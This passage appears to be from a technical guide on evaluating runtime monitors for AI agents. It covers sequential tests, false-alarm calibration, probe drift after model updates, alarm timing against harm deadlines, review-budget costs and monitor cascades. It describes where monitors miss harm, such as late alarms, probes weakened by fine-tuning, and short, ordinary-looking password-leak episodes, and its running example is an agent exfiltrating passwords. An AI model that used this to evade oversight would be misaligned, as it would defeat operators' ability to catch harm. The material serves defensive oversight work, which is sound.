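With a single threshold, only a session's most suspicious step determines whether an alarm is raised. A sequential test adds up evidence from every step, which should help when each step is only slightly suspicious. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) starts with any model that scores an agent's steps. After each step, it estimates how many times more likely the scores so far would be in a failed run than in a successful one, and it raises an alarm when this ratio is high enough. To set the threshold, it takes the highest ratio from each of a set of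 successful runs, ranks these values, and uses the one at a chosen rank.

On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, the false alarm limit was 40%. The sequential test caught 78% of the wrong answers, and a single threshold on the raw scores, also set by rank, caught 36%. But the single threshold's false alarm rate was only 12%, against 31% for the test, so it left most of its allowance unused. This is possibly because the scores came from a language model that stated probabilities in words, which tends to produce many ties.

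Schirmer and colleagues found much less difference. They compared single thresholds with both versions of this test on mathematics problems and on two sets of harmful exchanges. *A Simpler Method to Monitor Models*, a summary of the study, gives figures for a 20% limit:

| Data | Caught by a single threshold | Caught by the sequential test |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers by Mistral-7B | 80% | 80% |
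| Wrong answers by Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75% | 76% |
| Harmful replies (FineHarm) | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| Conversations provoking harm (Anthropic Red Teaming) | 32% | 54% |

The single threshold was clearly worse only on the last set, where harm may build up over several turns, but its alarms there came much earlier. On the mathematics problems, the quality of the scores mattered more than the method. When Schirmer and colleagues replaced a trained scoring model with Mistral's own confidence in its words, the share caught at a 30% limit fell from above 90% to about 50%.

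A single threshold is therefore a sensible starting point, since it needs no extra model of how scores develop. But the lowest limit Schirmer and colleagues tried was 5%, which is 25 times the 0.2% limit in the running example. The methods could well rank differently at the lower limit.

### Guarantees for runs with no fixed end

Calibrating on each session's highest score controls false alarms across the whole session, but it requires completed sessions about as long as future ones. An agent that runs for weeks may have no such sessions, and the chance of at least one false alarm can grow during its run until one is nearly certain.

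*Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) defines a stronger guarantee for such cases. The chance that the monitor ever raises a false alarm must stay below α for every process that fits the operator's model of normal behaviour. The operator can then check the result after every step and stop at any time.

The usual way to limit the chance of a false alarm is to have the monitor bet against the agent being harmless. The monitor starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies it at each step by a factor that averages at most 1 if the agent is harmless. A harmless agent's stake therefore can't grow on average, and by Ville's inequality the chance that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α. For a 5% limit, the monitor raises an alarm when the stake reaches 20, and for a 0.2% limit, when it reaches 500.

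Suppose a simple detector flags 10% of steps in harmless runs and 30% in harmful ones, independently at each step. Each flagged step multiplies the stake by 0.3/0.1 = 3, and each unflagged step multiplies it by 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78. In a harmless run the average factor is 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 0.78, which equals 1 apart from rounding. Six flags in a row raise the stake from 1 to 729, which sets off an alarm at the 0.2% limit. With 30% of steps flagged, a harmful run takes about 40 steps to set off that alarm, or about 20 steps at a 5% limit.

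A long harmless period makes detection slower still. After 30 harmless steps, the stake has typically fallen to about 0.03, and the monitor needs around 23 additional harmful steps to recover the loss. The operator can avoid this by resetting the stake, for example every day. But the false-alarm limit then applies to each day separately, so the overall chance of a false alarm grows with the number of days.

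In *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026) built monitors of this kind for control systems and a robot. The monitors use a danger score that shouldn't rise on average if the safety certificate is valid, and each rise in the score increases the stake. They need no calibration data because the certificate defines normal behaviour.

Language-model agents rarely come with such a definition, so the operator has to estimate what harmless scores look like, and errors in the estimate can break the guarantee. Schirmer and colleagues tested *E-valuator* on Mistral's answers with limits of 5% and 10%. With a threshold of 1/α, it exceeded both limits. With a threshold set by rank, it kept to them, but this threshold again depends on calibration data. Sadhuka and colleagues usually split the limit so that nine tenths covers false alarms and one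 tenth covers an unlucky calibration sample. For a 0.2% limit, this split needs about 4,700 harmless sessions, in addition to those used to estimate the ratio.

| Method | What stays within 0.2% | Main assumption | Fewest harmless sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank with 95% confidence | The true false-alarm rate, for 95% of calibration samples | Independent sessions from the same traffic | 1,497 |
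| Rule that holds on average | The false-alarm rate averaged over calibration samples | Past and future harmless sessions are interchangeable | 499 |
| Betting with a threshold of 1/α | The chance that a harmless run ever raises an alarm | The model of normal behaviour is correct | None |
| Estimated ratio with a threshold set by rank | The average chance that a harmless run raises an alarm | Independent sessions from the same traffic | About 4,700 |

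### When the agent or its tasks change

The assumption that future traffic resembles past traffic will usually fail first, as it did on AgentDojo. Betting methods have the same weakness if the new tasks produce behaviour that their model treats as abnormal. More calibration data from the old traffic can't help, since it only makes the estimate of the old false-alarm rate more precise.

Operators will quickly notice a rise in false alarms, but they could easily overlook a fall in the share of episodes caught. If the false-alarm rate in the example doubled, monitor B would raise about 412 alarms a day instead of 212, far outside the usual daily variation of about 15. If the monitor caught 6 episodes a day instead of 12, the total would drop only to 206, within that variation.

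An update to the agent's model can cause such a fall if the monitor reads activations. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on two open models, froze them, and tested them again after twelve kinds of update. Fine-tuning, which trains a model further on new data, reduced the AUROC by at least 0.05 in 43% to 54% of cases, depending on the method. Quantization, which stores the model's weights less precisely to save memory, did so in only 1% to 3% of cases.

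The loss was larger at low false-alarm rates. Across all the updates, the probe for high-stakes requests lost a median of 0.014 in AUROC but 12 percentage points in the share of those requests it caught at a 1% false-alarm rate. The 12-point figure is rough because each test set had at most about 150 negative examples. It also assumes someone resets the threshold to keep false alarms at 1%. With the old threshold, the false-alarm rate could change too.

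Duan found an easy repair that needs no labels. The operator runs the same prompts through the old and new models, then fits a map that turns the new activations back into the old ones. In a targeted test, this repaired all 111 probes that needed it. The standard was lenient, though, since a probe passed if it regained half its lost AUROC or rose above 0.70. An operator with a tight alarm budget would still have to recalibrate the threshold and check how much the probe catches.

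Recalibrating the false-alarm rate takes little time or effort when traffic is heavy. The example system handles 1,497 sessions in about 22 minutes, and reviewers need to read only the few highest-scoring ones. But sessions from 22 minutes of one afternoon may all come from a handful of customers, so it is better to sample over at least a full day, and preferably a week. Until the sample is complete, the operator has no valid threshold for the new agent and might cap the number of alarms or use a stricter threshold. Either would increase misses.

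Frequent recalibration also makes it more likely that at least one threshold will be too low. If each weekly threshold has a 5% chance of being too low, the chance of this happening at least once in a year is 93%. To be 95% confident about all 52 thresholds, the operator would need about 3,500 harmless sessions each week. The system here has enough sessions for that, but a small one might not.

None of these limits on false alarms guarantees that the monitor catches anything. Schirmer and colleagues show that an operator can limit the miss rate instead by calibrating on harmful units, but must then accept whatever false-alarm rate results. They say that sequential tests can't limit the miss rate, although Sadhuka and colleagues point out that swapping the two hypotheses could limit misses in the same way as false alarms.

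The minimum-sample formula applies here too, so limiting misses to 10% with 95% confidence requires at least 29 independent harmful episodes. The example traffic contains 20 harmful episodes a day, but reviewers see only the 12 that monitor B already catches. Calibrating on those 12 would make the miss rate look much lower than it is. The operator's staff could write test attacks instead, but these may not resemble real ones.

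## Checking that the alarm comes in time to act

Monitor B catches 12 of the day's 20 harmful episodes, but that count includes every episode in which the alarm comes before the session ends. If an agent emails out a password at action 23 and the alarm comes at action 40, the episode counts as caught even though the password has already been sent.

*Detection Is Not Early Warning* (De Negri, Sartori and colleagues, 2026) separates three jobs for a monitor: giving a verdict on finished output, detecting a failure under way, and warning before a failure begins. A verdict is enough for an operator who only wants to know which accounts to ban. Detecting a failure under way helps when harm accumulates, as when an agent deletes files one by one. But preventing a single irreversible action, such as sending a harmful email, requires either a warning or a check on the action before it runs.

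### Adding a deadline to the miss rate

An episode's deadline is the last action at which someone could still prevent the harm, as marked in *StepSafe*. Write *a* for the action at which the first alarm comes, *r* for the number of actions the agent takes while someone responds, and *d* for the deadline. The alarm is in time if

*a* + *r* ≤ *d*.

The miss rate with a deadline is the share of harmful episodes that have no alarm in time.

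In the earlier example of an agent that searches for passwords at action 12 and emails them at action 23, the deadline is action 22. If the agent acts every 20 seconds and reviewers need five minutes, *r* is 15, and even an alarm at action 12 comes too late. If the alarm pauses the agent, *r* is zero and any alarm up to action 22 is in time, but each of the 200 false alarms a day holds up a harmless session for five minutes or more.

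A deadline can change which monitor looks better. Suppose 7 of monitor B's 12 catches are in time, and monitor C, with the same number of alarms, catches only 10 episodes, 9 of them in time. B has the lower ordinary miss rate (40% versus 50%), but C has the lower miss rate when late catches count as misses (55% versus 65%). It makes sense to report both rates because late alarms still have some value. For example, the operator can still change a leaked password.

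Whether a warning comes early enough depends on who has to respond. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, cites a monitor for autonomous driving that gives 15.84 seconds of warning, which the survey describes as meaningful time for a human supervisor. That may be enough for someone already watching the road, but a reviewer who first has to open and read a transcript needs longer.

An alarm can also come too early. An alarm set off by a harmless command at action 3 meets any deadline, but reviewers who see only the record so far will find nothing wrong and close the alarm. With such reviewers, an alarm should get credit only if it comes at or after the first observable sign of trouble. *ProMAS* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which forecasts errors in teams of agents, treats an alarm before the first error as a false alarm, whereas De Negri and colleagues would count it as a warning.

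### Equal AUROC, different timing

De Negri and colleagues developed PREWARN, an evaluation method that requires the start of each failure to be marked and the threshold to be fixed in advance. They tried it on loops, in which a language model starts repeating itself and continues until it reaches its length limit. This failure involves no harmful action. Three open models (Apertus, Llama 3.1 and Mistral) each answered 3,630 prompts ten times, with a limit of 4,096 tokens (words or pieces of words). On the main test set, between 3% and 9% of responses ended in a loop. Claude Sonnet 5 marked where each loop began, and human reviewers checked the marks in the test data.

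Every looping response runs to the token limit, so a rule that flags only the last permitted token has an AUROC of about 0.999 on all three models. This rule can never provide early warning, because its alarm comes only when the response ends, typically about 3,000 tokens or more after the loop begins.

The main monitors were probes on the models' activations, trained to give high scores starting 256 tokens before the onset of a loop. Their thresholds allowed alarms on at most 5% of healthy validation responses. The table shows the simplest version of the probe, which leaves the model unchanged. A loop counts as not caught in time if no alarm came before its onset. The random alarms have the same 5% budget.

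| Model | AUROC of the length rule | AUROC of the probe | Probe misses entirely | Probe misses in time | Random alarms miss in time | Probe's median first alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | 0.9990 | 0.9994 | 0% | 34% | 92% | 172 tokens before onset |
| Llama | 0.9988 | 0.9986 | 0% | 41% | 90% | 137 tokens before onset |
| Mistral | 0.9995 | 0.9916 | 1% | 74% | 94% | 108 tokens after onset |

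On Mistral, the probe flagged tokens just before a loop began no more often than earlier tokens, so it gave no clear warning of a loop. The probe could still stop a loop soon after it started.

Probes with nearly the same AUROC also differed in how often they warned before a loop began. Two probes on Apertus had AUROCs of 0.9981 and 0.9982, but the first warned before 48% of the loops it flagged and the second before 72%. AUROC doesn't reflect this difference because it uses only the highest score in each response, wherever that score falls. De Negri and colleagues demonstrated this by shuffling the scores within each response, which left AUROC unchanged but put about 95% of first alarms before the onset. When they instead deleted every score except the highest, that share fell to 1% or 2%.

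The Epic Sepsis Model, a hospital model that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, had an AUROC of 0.87 over all its predictions. The AUROC fell to 0.62 on predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis, and to 0.47, slightly worse than chance, on those made before clinicians had ordered the first tests or treatment. The model may have relied partly on signs that clinicians already suspected sepsis.

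A tighter alarm budget also makes alarms later. With a 5% budget, one of the stronger Apertus probes raised its first alarm before the onset in 70% of the loops it flagged, and the median first alarm came 214 tokens before the onset. With a 1% budget, the share fell to 43%, and the median first alarm came 41 tokens after the onset. The limit in the running example is 0.2%, so an operator can't assume that warning times measured at 5% will hold.

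On Apertus, Claude marked ten of 139 loop onsets between 380 and 1,250 tokens later than the human reviewer did, which would make some late alarms appear to come before the loop. On Apertus and Llama, loops also usually start after a healthy response would have ended, so the probes may partly be measuring response length.

On prompts from two sources left out of training, the simple probes for Llama and Mistral gave a warning before the loop began in only 20% and 12% of the loops they flagged, respectively. Their false-alarm rate on these prompts was below 1%, so a threshold that used the whole alarm budget might restore some of the early warnings. The study doesn't test whether similar signs precede harmful commands.

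### Plotting delay against false alarms

Other fields have long plotted delay directly. In *Activity Monitoring*, Fawcett and Provost (1999) grouped fraud detection with other tasks in which a program watches for interesting changes in behaviour. In slides with the same title, Provost (2001) gives the example of a thief who starts making calls on a customer's phone account. The benefit of an alarm depends on when it comes, and Provost recommends counting false alarms per unit of time.

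The activity monitoring operating characteristic (AMOC) curve plots the average time to detection against the false-alarm rate as the threshold varies. *Epidemic Surveillance Using an Electronic Medical Record*, for example, uses AMOC curves to compare eight ways of identifying cases in a simulated influenza epidemic.

A missed outbreak has no detection time, so the average needs a rule for misses. *Disease surveillance using a hidden Markov model* assigns them 28 days. The assigned value can largely determine the average. If monitor B catches 12 episodes with an average delay of 10 actions and misses 8, the overall average is 26 actions when each miss counts as 50 and 46 when each counts as 100. A miss rate with a deadline avoids this arbitrary penalty, but the operator has to know the deadline.

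A false alarm before the outbreak can also distort the measured delay. *A Bayesian approach for detecting a disease that is not being modeled* records a delay of zero in that case, as if the alarm had been perfectly timed. For harm that builds up gradually, a better measure is the share of an outbreak's cases that had already occurred at detection, as in *Using decision fusion methods to improve outbreak detection in disease surveillance*. If an agent steals 40 files and the alarm comes after the tenth, a quarter of the harm has already occurred at detection.

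Statisticians study this trade-off under the name change detection. According to the survey *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021), a higher threshold gives fewer false alarms but a longer delay. The standard method, CUSUM (cumulative sum), keeps a running total of the evidence for a change. At each step, it adds the logarithm of how many times more likely the latest observation would be after a change than before it. If the total falls below zero, CUSUM resets it to zero. Like resetting a betting monitor's stake, this keeps a long harmless period from slowing later detection. However, with these resets, CUSUM limits only how often false alarms occur, not the probability that one ever occurs.

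*Beyond boundaries* (2024), a history of the statistician Gary Lorden's work, describes how Lorden measured false alarms by the average time until the first one on harmless data, and delay by its worst case. In 1971 he proved that CUSUM comes close to the shortest possible delay when false alarms are rare. That delay is roughly

delay ≈ log(average number of steps to a false alarm) / *D*,

where *D* is the average evidence that each harmful step provides. For the simple detector in the betting example, which flags 10% of harmless steps and 30% of harmful ones, *D* is about 0.15. With one false alarm per 500 harmless steps, the delay is about 40 steps. With one per 50,000, it is about 70. Making false alarms a hundred times rarer therefore adds only 30 steps, but even 40 is too slow for most episodes in a 50-action session. Doubling the evidence per step would halve the delay.

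Itkin (2026), in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, used this theory to find the shortest delay any detector could achieve in detecting that a model had begun making unsupported claims. On one dataset, the minimum delay was about 1.3 tokens at a 1% false-alarm rate. A trained detector took about ten times as long, even counting only the onsets it caught. Itkin concludes that more informative scores would help most, since recalibrating a score doesn't add information.

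### Lead counted from the end of a run

Many agent studies know only that a run failed, not when it went wrong, so they count lead time backwards from the end. The monitor in *CURA* uses CUSUM to add up signs of trouble in a desktop agent's run, such as revisited screens and remarks about going in circles. On 361 tasks with 71 failures, it had these results:

| False-alarm budget | Actual false-alarm rate | Failures caught | Median steps before the end |
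|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.4% | 28.2% | 42 |
| 10% | 6.6% | 42.3% | 31 |
| 20% | 15.9% | 60.6% | 19 |

The median warning gets longer as the budget gets tighter because it covers only the failures caught. The stricter thresholds probably leave mainly long runs, which have more steps remaining when the alarm comes. No failure got an earlier alarm, since raising the threshold can only delay an alarm or remove it.

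A long lead between the alarm and the end of the run doesn't mean the alarm was early. If the agent emails a password at action 23, the alarm comes at action 30 and the run ends at action 61, the lead is 31 actions, but the alarm is seven actions too late. Measuring lead this way works when the end of the run is the deadline, as when the only harm is an unfinished task and someone can still correct the agent.

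A short lead is more informative, because an alarm raised when the run is almost over is late by any standard. Huang and colleagues found that two older methods caught between 81% and 100% of failed runs on three of four benchmarks, but the average lead of the older methods they tested was only 3% to 12% of the run. Their own monitor had an average lead of 15% to 39%. Agents may also be late to predict their own failure. In *BAGEN* (2026), models on failing runs still predicted success more than 70% of the time after using 60% of their budget, and their forecasts became much less optimistic only in the last fifth.

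Simple alarms based on run length also compare well with *CURA*'s more complicated signals. At a 10% budget, *CURA*'s monitor caught 41% of failures on held-out data, while alarms based on the number of tokens or steps each caught 34%, a gap of about five failures. At 20%, the monitor caught 56%, against 38% for tokens and 47% for steps. At 5%, the token alarm did slightly better than the monitor (27% versus 24%). The simple alarms had a small advantage because they were scored on the same data used to set their thresholds.

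At the 10% budget, the monitor caught 61% of failures on tasks that involved several applications, but none on media-player or document tasks, where the agent usually finished quickly and confidently. Leaking a password may take only a few ordinary-looking actions, so it probably resembles the failures this monitor misses.

### Warning before a violation

Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026), in *SAFETYDRIFT*, measure warning time back from the violation itself, which is a better reference point. Their monitor places an agent at one of five risk levels, from safe to violated, based on the most sensitive data the agent has read, the most powerful tool it has used and whether its actions can be undone. They model movement between levels as a Markov chain, in which the next level depends only on the current one, and estimate the chance of each move from 285 training runs. Applying those chances five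 times gives the probability of a violation within five steps, and the monitor raises an alarm when that probability is too high.

The monitor uses separate estimates for four task categories. In research and communication tasks, an agent at the "mild" level has an 85% chance of a violation within five steps, while in system administration and debugging the chance is below 5% whatever the agent's level. On 72 test runs, the monitor caught 36 of 38 violations, gave false alarms on 4 of 34 safe runs, and warned an average of 3.7 steps before the violation.

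Flagging every communication and data-handling run before the agent does anything would work about as well as the monitor. Of the 200 runs in those two categories, 180 contained a violation, compared with 6 of the other 157. This simple rule would catch 97% of violations, with false alarms on 12% of safe runs, and would give the longest possible warning. Dhodapkar and Pishori compare their monitor with keyword matching and language-model judges, but not with this rule. The 3.7 steps are therefore little evidence that the monitor can tell when a particular run is about to go wrong. The paper's labels are also crude, since an irreversible email sent after reading sensitive data counts as a violation even if the agent left that data out of the email.

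### Whether acting beats carrying on

An alarm that comes in time is useful only if the response improves the outcome. In *CURA*, each alarm at the 20% budget called in a stronger model, Claude Opus 5, which could correct the agent or make it plan again. When the study reran 70 of the failed tasks, the alarm came on 38 and the agent solved 23. Replacing the planner with the stronger model on all 70 also solved 23, so calling the stronger model only after an alarm worked as well and used it on about half the tasks. But thirteen of the changed results in each group could be due to chance differences between runs. The study also didn't try intervening at random moments, so it doesn't show how much the alarm's timing contributed.

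The same threshold also flagged 46 of the 290 tasks that the agent had originally solved. Reruns with the stronger model on call solved only 38 of these, a loss of 8, so the net gain was 15 tasks.

*RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) compared responses more directly by using simulated robot arms, which the researchers could reset to any saved moment. From each moment, they repeatedly tried both letting the arm carry on and running a scripted recovery, in which it stops, sometimes lowers and releases the object, and backs away. They looked for the latest moment from which each response succeeded at least half the time.

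For one robot controller, 14 of 66 failures had such a moment when the robot carried on, and 33 did when it used the scripted recovery. In the 13 failures that had one under both responses, the scripted recovery moved it later by a median of 40 steps. With a deliberately weakened controller, however, the scripted recovery reduced the number of recoverable failures from 50 to 43 out of 51. An episode's deadline depends on the response, so an operator who changes the response has to mark the deadlines again. The rate of late alarms should also be compared with chance, because random alarms came after the deadline in about 73% of the recoverable failures.

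Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues then asked when it pays to stop the robot and start again. With *b* for the share of runs that fail and *n* for the miss rate, stopping is worthwhile only if the false-alarm rate is below

[*b* / (1 − *b*)] × (1 − *n*) × *s* / *k*,

where *s* is the average saving from stopping a failed run early and *k* is the extra cost of stopping a good one. In the main test, 13.7% of runs failed and one monitor caught 87.9% of them, an average of 87 steps before the time limit. If a reset costs as much as ten typical successful runs, the highest affordable false-alarm rate is 1.0%. The monitor's actual rate was 7.25%. Even a perfect detector that raised its alarm at the first step could afford only about 3%. Pricing a reset at just two successful runs still left the monitor worse than never intervening.

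The usual measures did not reveal this. Five measures of detection and timing favoured the monitors in 61 of 75 comparisons, but no monitor was shown to cost less than never intervening in any of the 15 cost comparisons. Run length was again part of the reason. Every failed run lasted until the time limit, so the number of steps alone predicted failure with an AUROC of 1.000. When the evaluation covered only the early part of each run, the AUROC of the monitor in the worked example fell from 0.979 to 0.637.

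These results don't rule out intervention in general. With a weakened controller that failed more often, one type of monitor reduced costs in some tests. All the failures were also timeouts, so stopping early could save only time. Stopping a password leak could be worth far more. In the running example, monitor B makes 12 catches and raises 200 false alarms. If all 12 catches prevented harm, each would have to do as much good as about 17 false alarms do harm for the monitor to break even. If only 7 come in time and the late ones are worth nothing, that number rises to about 29.

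## Choosing the size of the alarm budget

So far the limit has been fixed at 210 reviews a day, but an operator can change it by employing more or fewer reviewers. An operator can set the budget by capacity, dividing the available reviewing hours by the time one review takes, and then try to catch as much harm as possible with that many alarms. Pramod et al. and Gao both use a version of this rule that caps the false-alarm rate. Gao also describes the alternative of maximising the benefit of catches minus the cost of false alarms and of running the monitor. Gao chose the cap because the experiments did not measure the cost of a needless review or block.

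A capacity rule makes the best use of a given review team, but it can't be used to determine whether the team is the right size. To decide that, the operator has to weigh the cost of reviews against the harm from misses.

### The cheapest point on the curve

Suppose there are *N* review units containing *M* harmful episodes, each review costs *r*, and each miss costs *c*. With alarm fraction τ and miss rate *n*,

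total cost = *rN*τ + *cMn*.

The first term is the cost of reviews and the second is the damage from missed episodes. The miss cost *c* should include only harm that an alarm would have prevented, so catching an episode late saves less than *c*. The formula also assumes that reviewers recognise every harmful session they open. The review cost *r* depends on what an alarm does, and if it stops the whole agent, *r* must include the cost of the interrupted work.

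Raising the alarm fraction by a small amount dτ adds *rN* dτ to the review bill and saves *cM* times the fall in the miss rate. More alarms are worth having until the two are equal, so at the cheapest point the curve's downward slope is

−d*n*/dτ = *rN* / (*cM*).

If a review costs $20 and a miss costs $10,000, the right-hand side is 10 on the example traffic. The operator should keep lowering the threshold as long as flagging another 1% of sessions would cut the miss rate by more than ten percentage points. A single session is worth reviewing if its chance of containing an episode is above *r*/*c*, which here is 1 in 500.

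On a Molchan diagram with ordinary axes, all points with the same total cost lie on a straight line that slopes down to the right. The lowest-cost point is where such a line first touches the curve as it slides outwards from the bottom left corner without tilting. When misses cost more, the lines are flatter and touch the curve further to the right, where there are more alarms and fewer misses. A logarithmic axis bends the lines, so it is easier to enlarge the left edge of an ordinary plot. Molchan and Keilis-Borok show that the method also works for some curved lines of equal cost, which an operator would need if reviews beyond a certain number required overtime pay.

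*Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments* gives the same construction for ROC curves, where the lines slope upwards and the best point is the first one a line touches as it moves in from the top left. Among several classifiers, only those on the tightest convex curve around them all can have the lowest expected loss for some weighting of misses against false alarms.

Costs also differ between kinds of work. Molchan shows that if alarms cost more in some regions than in others, each region needs its own threshold, equal to the cost of its alarms divided by the cost of a miss. The same reasoning applies when the cost of a miss varies. If a miss would cost $100,000 in a session with access to production passwords, a $20 review is worthwhile when the risk is at least 1 in 5,000, but if a miss would cost $1,000, the risk has to be at least 1 in 50. *Removable Defects* (2026) traces this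 rule to Chow's work on when a classifier should decline to decide, and argues that a system is badly built if its operator can't change the threshold as the stakes rise.

### What monitors A and B are worth

Monitors A and B each have three listed points, at false-alarm rates of 0.2%, 5% and 20%. Since straight lines join the points, the cheapest choice is always one of these points, reviewing nothing, or reviewing everything. The table is based on an assumed cost of $20 per review and leaves out the cost of running the monitors.

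| Choice | Alarms a day | Daily review bill | Episodes missed a day | Cheapest if a miss costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review nothing | 0 | $0 | 20 | Under about $350 |
| B at 0.2% | 212 | $4,240 | 8 | $350 to $16,000 |
| A at 5% | 5,017 | $100,340 | 2 | $16,000 to $167,000 |
| A at 20% | 20,016 | $400,320 | 0.2 | $167,000 to $8 million |
| Review everything | 100,000 | $2,000,000 | 0 | Over $8 million |

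Each break-even is the extra review bill divided by the number of extra catches:

- B at 0.2% costs $4,240 more than reviewing nothing and catches 12 more episodes, so it pays once a miss costs more than $4,240 / 12 = $353.
- Moving to A at 5% adds $96,100 and catches 6 more, which gives $16,017.
- Moving to A at 20% adds $299,980 and catches 1.8 more, which gives about $167,000.
- Reviewing everything adds $1,599,680 to catch the last 0.2, which gives about $8 million.

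The other three points are never the cheapest, because at each false-alarm rate the competing monitor catches more for almost the same cost. Which monitor is better therefore depends on the cost of a miss. B is better if a miss costs $5,000, and A is better if it costs $50,000.

An operator who has both A and B can also toss a coin for each session to choose between B with its 0.2% threshold and A with its 5% threshold. This would produce about 2,610 alarms a day and catch 15 episodes on average. With the same number of alarms, A alone would catch 12 and B alone 13.5.

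An operator who has monitor B and is content with a fixed team that does 210 reviews a day is acting as if a miss costs between $350 and $16,000. If a miss actually costs $50,000, the operator should switch to A and hire about 24 times as many reviewers. If only B is available, the operator shouldn't expand even to the 5% point until a miss costs about $32,000, because the 4,800 extra reviews would catch only three more episodes.

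*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) derives a rule for reviewing individual agent actions without a monitor. If costs are proportional, the operator should review every action when the expected harm from an unreviewed one exceeds the cost of a review, and otherwise none. On the example traffic, reviewing everything becomes worthwhile when a miss costs more than $100,000. With monitor B, reviewing some actions becomes worthwhile at $353, which is lower by a factor of 283, the monitor's probability gain. If errors in unreviewed actions spread to later ones, reviewing only some actions can be cheapest even without a monitor.

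All the break-evens are proportional to the review cost. If a blocking monitor's alarm only makes the agent retry, which costs perhaps 20 cents, A at 5% becomes the cheapest choice when a miss costs about $160.

### Prices hidden in weights

Some operators choose a threshold by weighting error rates, which also implicitly sets a price on a miss. With the weights that Kramár and colleagues use, one miss counts as much as about 500 false alarms on the example traffic, or $10,000 at $20 a review. At the 1.9% base rate of the coding sessions, the same weights make a miss count as much as about five false alarms, or $100. An operator who copies the weights to traffic with a different base rate therefore changes the price of a miss without meaning to.

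The opposite mistake is to keep the penalties for errors but trust the base rate of a test set. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, tested a guard that decides which of a coding agent's actions to send to a person. The penalty was 1 for a false alarm, 5 for letting through an action that needed approval, and 50 for letting through one that the guard should have blocked. The policy with the lowest total penalty sent almost everything to the person, but 83 of the 125 test actions were dangerous. On that set, the average penalty per action is 0.58 for sending everything and 14.5 for sending nothing. If only one action in 5,000 were dangerous, sending everything would incur about 100 times the penalty of sending nothing, even with a penalty of 50 for each dangerous action let through. Turan notes that the result depends on the chosen penalties, but it depends just as much on the mix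 of actions.

### Cost curves and decision curves

Other fields have long compared classifiers over a range of error costs. Drummond and Holte's cost curves plot expected cost, scaled to between 0 and 1, against a single number that combines the error costs with the base rate. *Elaboration on Two Points* presents the curves as a way to find when one classifier significantly outperforms another, even if neither the error costs nor the base rate is known.

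Each threshold gives a straight line on such a plot. A simpler version for the example would have the cost of a miss on the horizontal axis and the total daily cost on the vertical axis. The line for B at 0.2% starts at $4,240 and rises by $8 for every extra dollar of miss cost, because B misses eight episodes. The line for A at 5% starts at $100,340 and rises by $2. The two lines cross at a miss cost of $16,017. The lowest line at each miss cost forms the cost curve, and its corners are the break-even points in the table.

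Medicine has a close relative, decision-curve analysis, which Vickers and Elkin introduced in 2006. According to *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, it begins with a threshold probability *t*, the lowest chance of disease at which a doctor would treat or investigate further. The net benefit is then

net benefit = true positives / *N* − [*t* / (1 − *t*)] × false positives / *N*.

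A doctor with a threshold of 10% accepts nine needless treatments for each useful one, so net benefit subtracts a ninth of a true positive for each false positive. The plot shows the test's net benefit at each threshold, along with the net benefit of treating everyone and of treating no one. A test is worth using only at thresholds where its net benefit is higher than both.

For the monitors, *t* is *r*/*c*. At $20 a review and $10,000 a miss, each false alarm cancels about 0.002 of a catch. The net benefit is 11.6 catches a day for B at 0.2% and 8.0 for A at 5%. Reviewing everything has a net benefit of −180, far worse than reviewing nothing. At $50,000 a miss, A's net benefit rises to 16.0 and B's to 11.9. Comparing monitors with doing nothing matters in practice, because the robot monitors that Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues tested scored well on detection, but in the main tests none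 was shown to be cheaper than never intervening.

*Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (Millard, Sperrin and colleagues, 2025) shows that decision curves and Brier curves, a kind of cost curve, always lead to the same choice of model at a given threshold, but can lead to different choices when averaged over thresholds. Decision curves keep the cost of a miss fixed and vary the cost of a false alarm, while Brier curves keep the sum of the two costs fixed, so the two averages weight the costs differently. An operator who believes a miss costs between $5,000 and $12,000 doesn't need to average, because B at 0.2% is cheapest throughout that range. If the range is $5,000 to $50,000, the choice depends on which costs are more likely, and a standard area under either curve can't settle that.

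Both kinds of curve usually also assume that a model's scores are true probabilities, so that a doctor with a 10% threshold can act on scores above 0.10. A monitor's suspicion score from 1 to 10 isn't a probability. Millard and colleagues suggest also plotting the best net benefit that any cut-off could achieve at each trade-off between false alarms and misses, as the example does for A and B. The gap between the two plots shows how much an operator could gain just by converting the scores into accurate probabilities.

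### Cascades

In a cascade, a cheap monitor reads everything and passes suspicious cases to a stronger model, which passes the worst of them to people. If *h*₁ and *f*₁ are the first stage's catch rate and false-alarm rate, and *h*₂ and *f*₂ are the second stage's rates on the sessions it receives, then

share caught = *h*₁*h*₂ and false-alarm rate = *f*₁*f*₂.

Suppose monitor A is the first stage, at its 5% point, and passes 5,017 sessions to the stronger model, 18 of them harmful. The stronger model then flags 15 of the 18 harmful sessions and 195 of the 4,999 harmless ones. People get 210 alarms, exactly as many as they can read, and catch 15 episodes. With the same budget, they would catch 12 with B and only 6 with A alone. Later stages can't recover what the first stage misses, so the first stage mainly has to avoid misses, while the last stage has to keep the number of alarms low.

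If the stronger model costs 50 cents a session, the cascade costs about $6,700 a day, while running that model on all the traffic would cost $50,000 a day before any human review. The cascade is the cheapest of the three options when a miss costs between about $820 and about $31,000. Below that range B at 0.2% is cheaper, and above it A at 5% is cheaper.

The second stage's rates have to be measured on sessions that the first stage sent to it. Suppose the stronger model flags 1% of all harmless traffic when used alone. The cascade raises 50 false alarms a day if the stronger model's mistakes are independent of A's, but it could raise as many as 1,000 if both flag the same odd but harmless sessions.

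In the cascade that Kramár and colleagues tested, by contrast, a very high probe score can raise an alarm on its own. The catch rate is therefore the share of attacks that the probe flags outright plus the share that it scores as uncertain and the language model then flags. One version had a lower weighted error than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost. Sending more cases to the language model eventually increased the error. The error bars are wide, though, so the evidence is stronger for the large saving than for the lower error.

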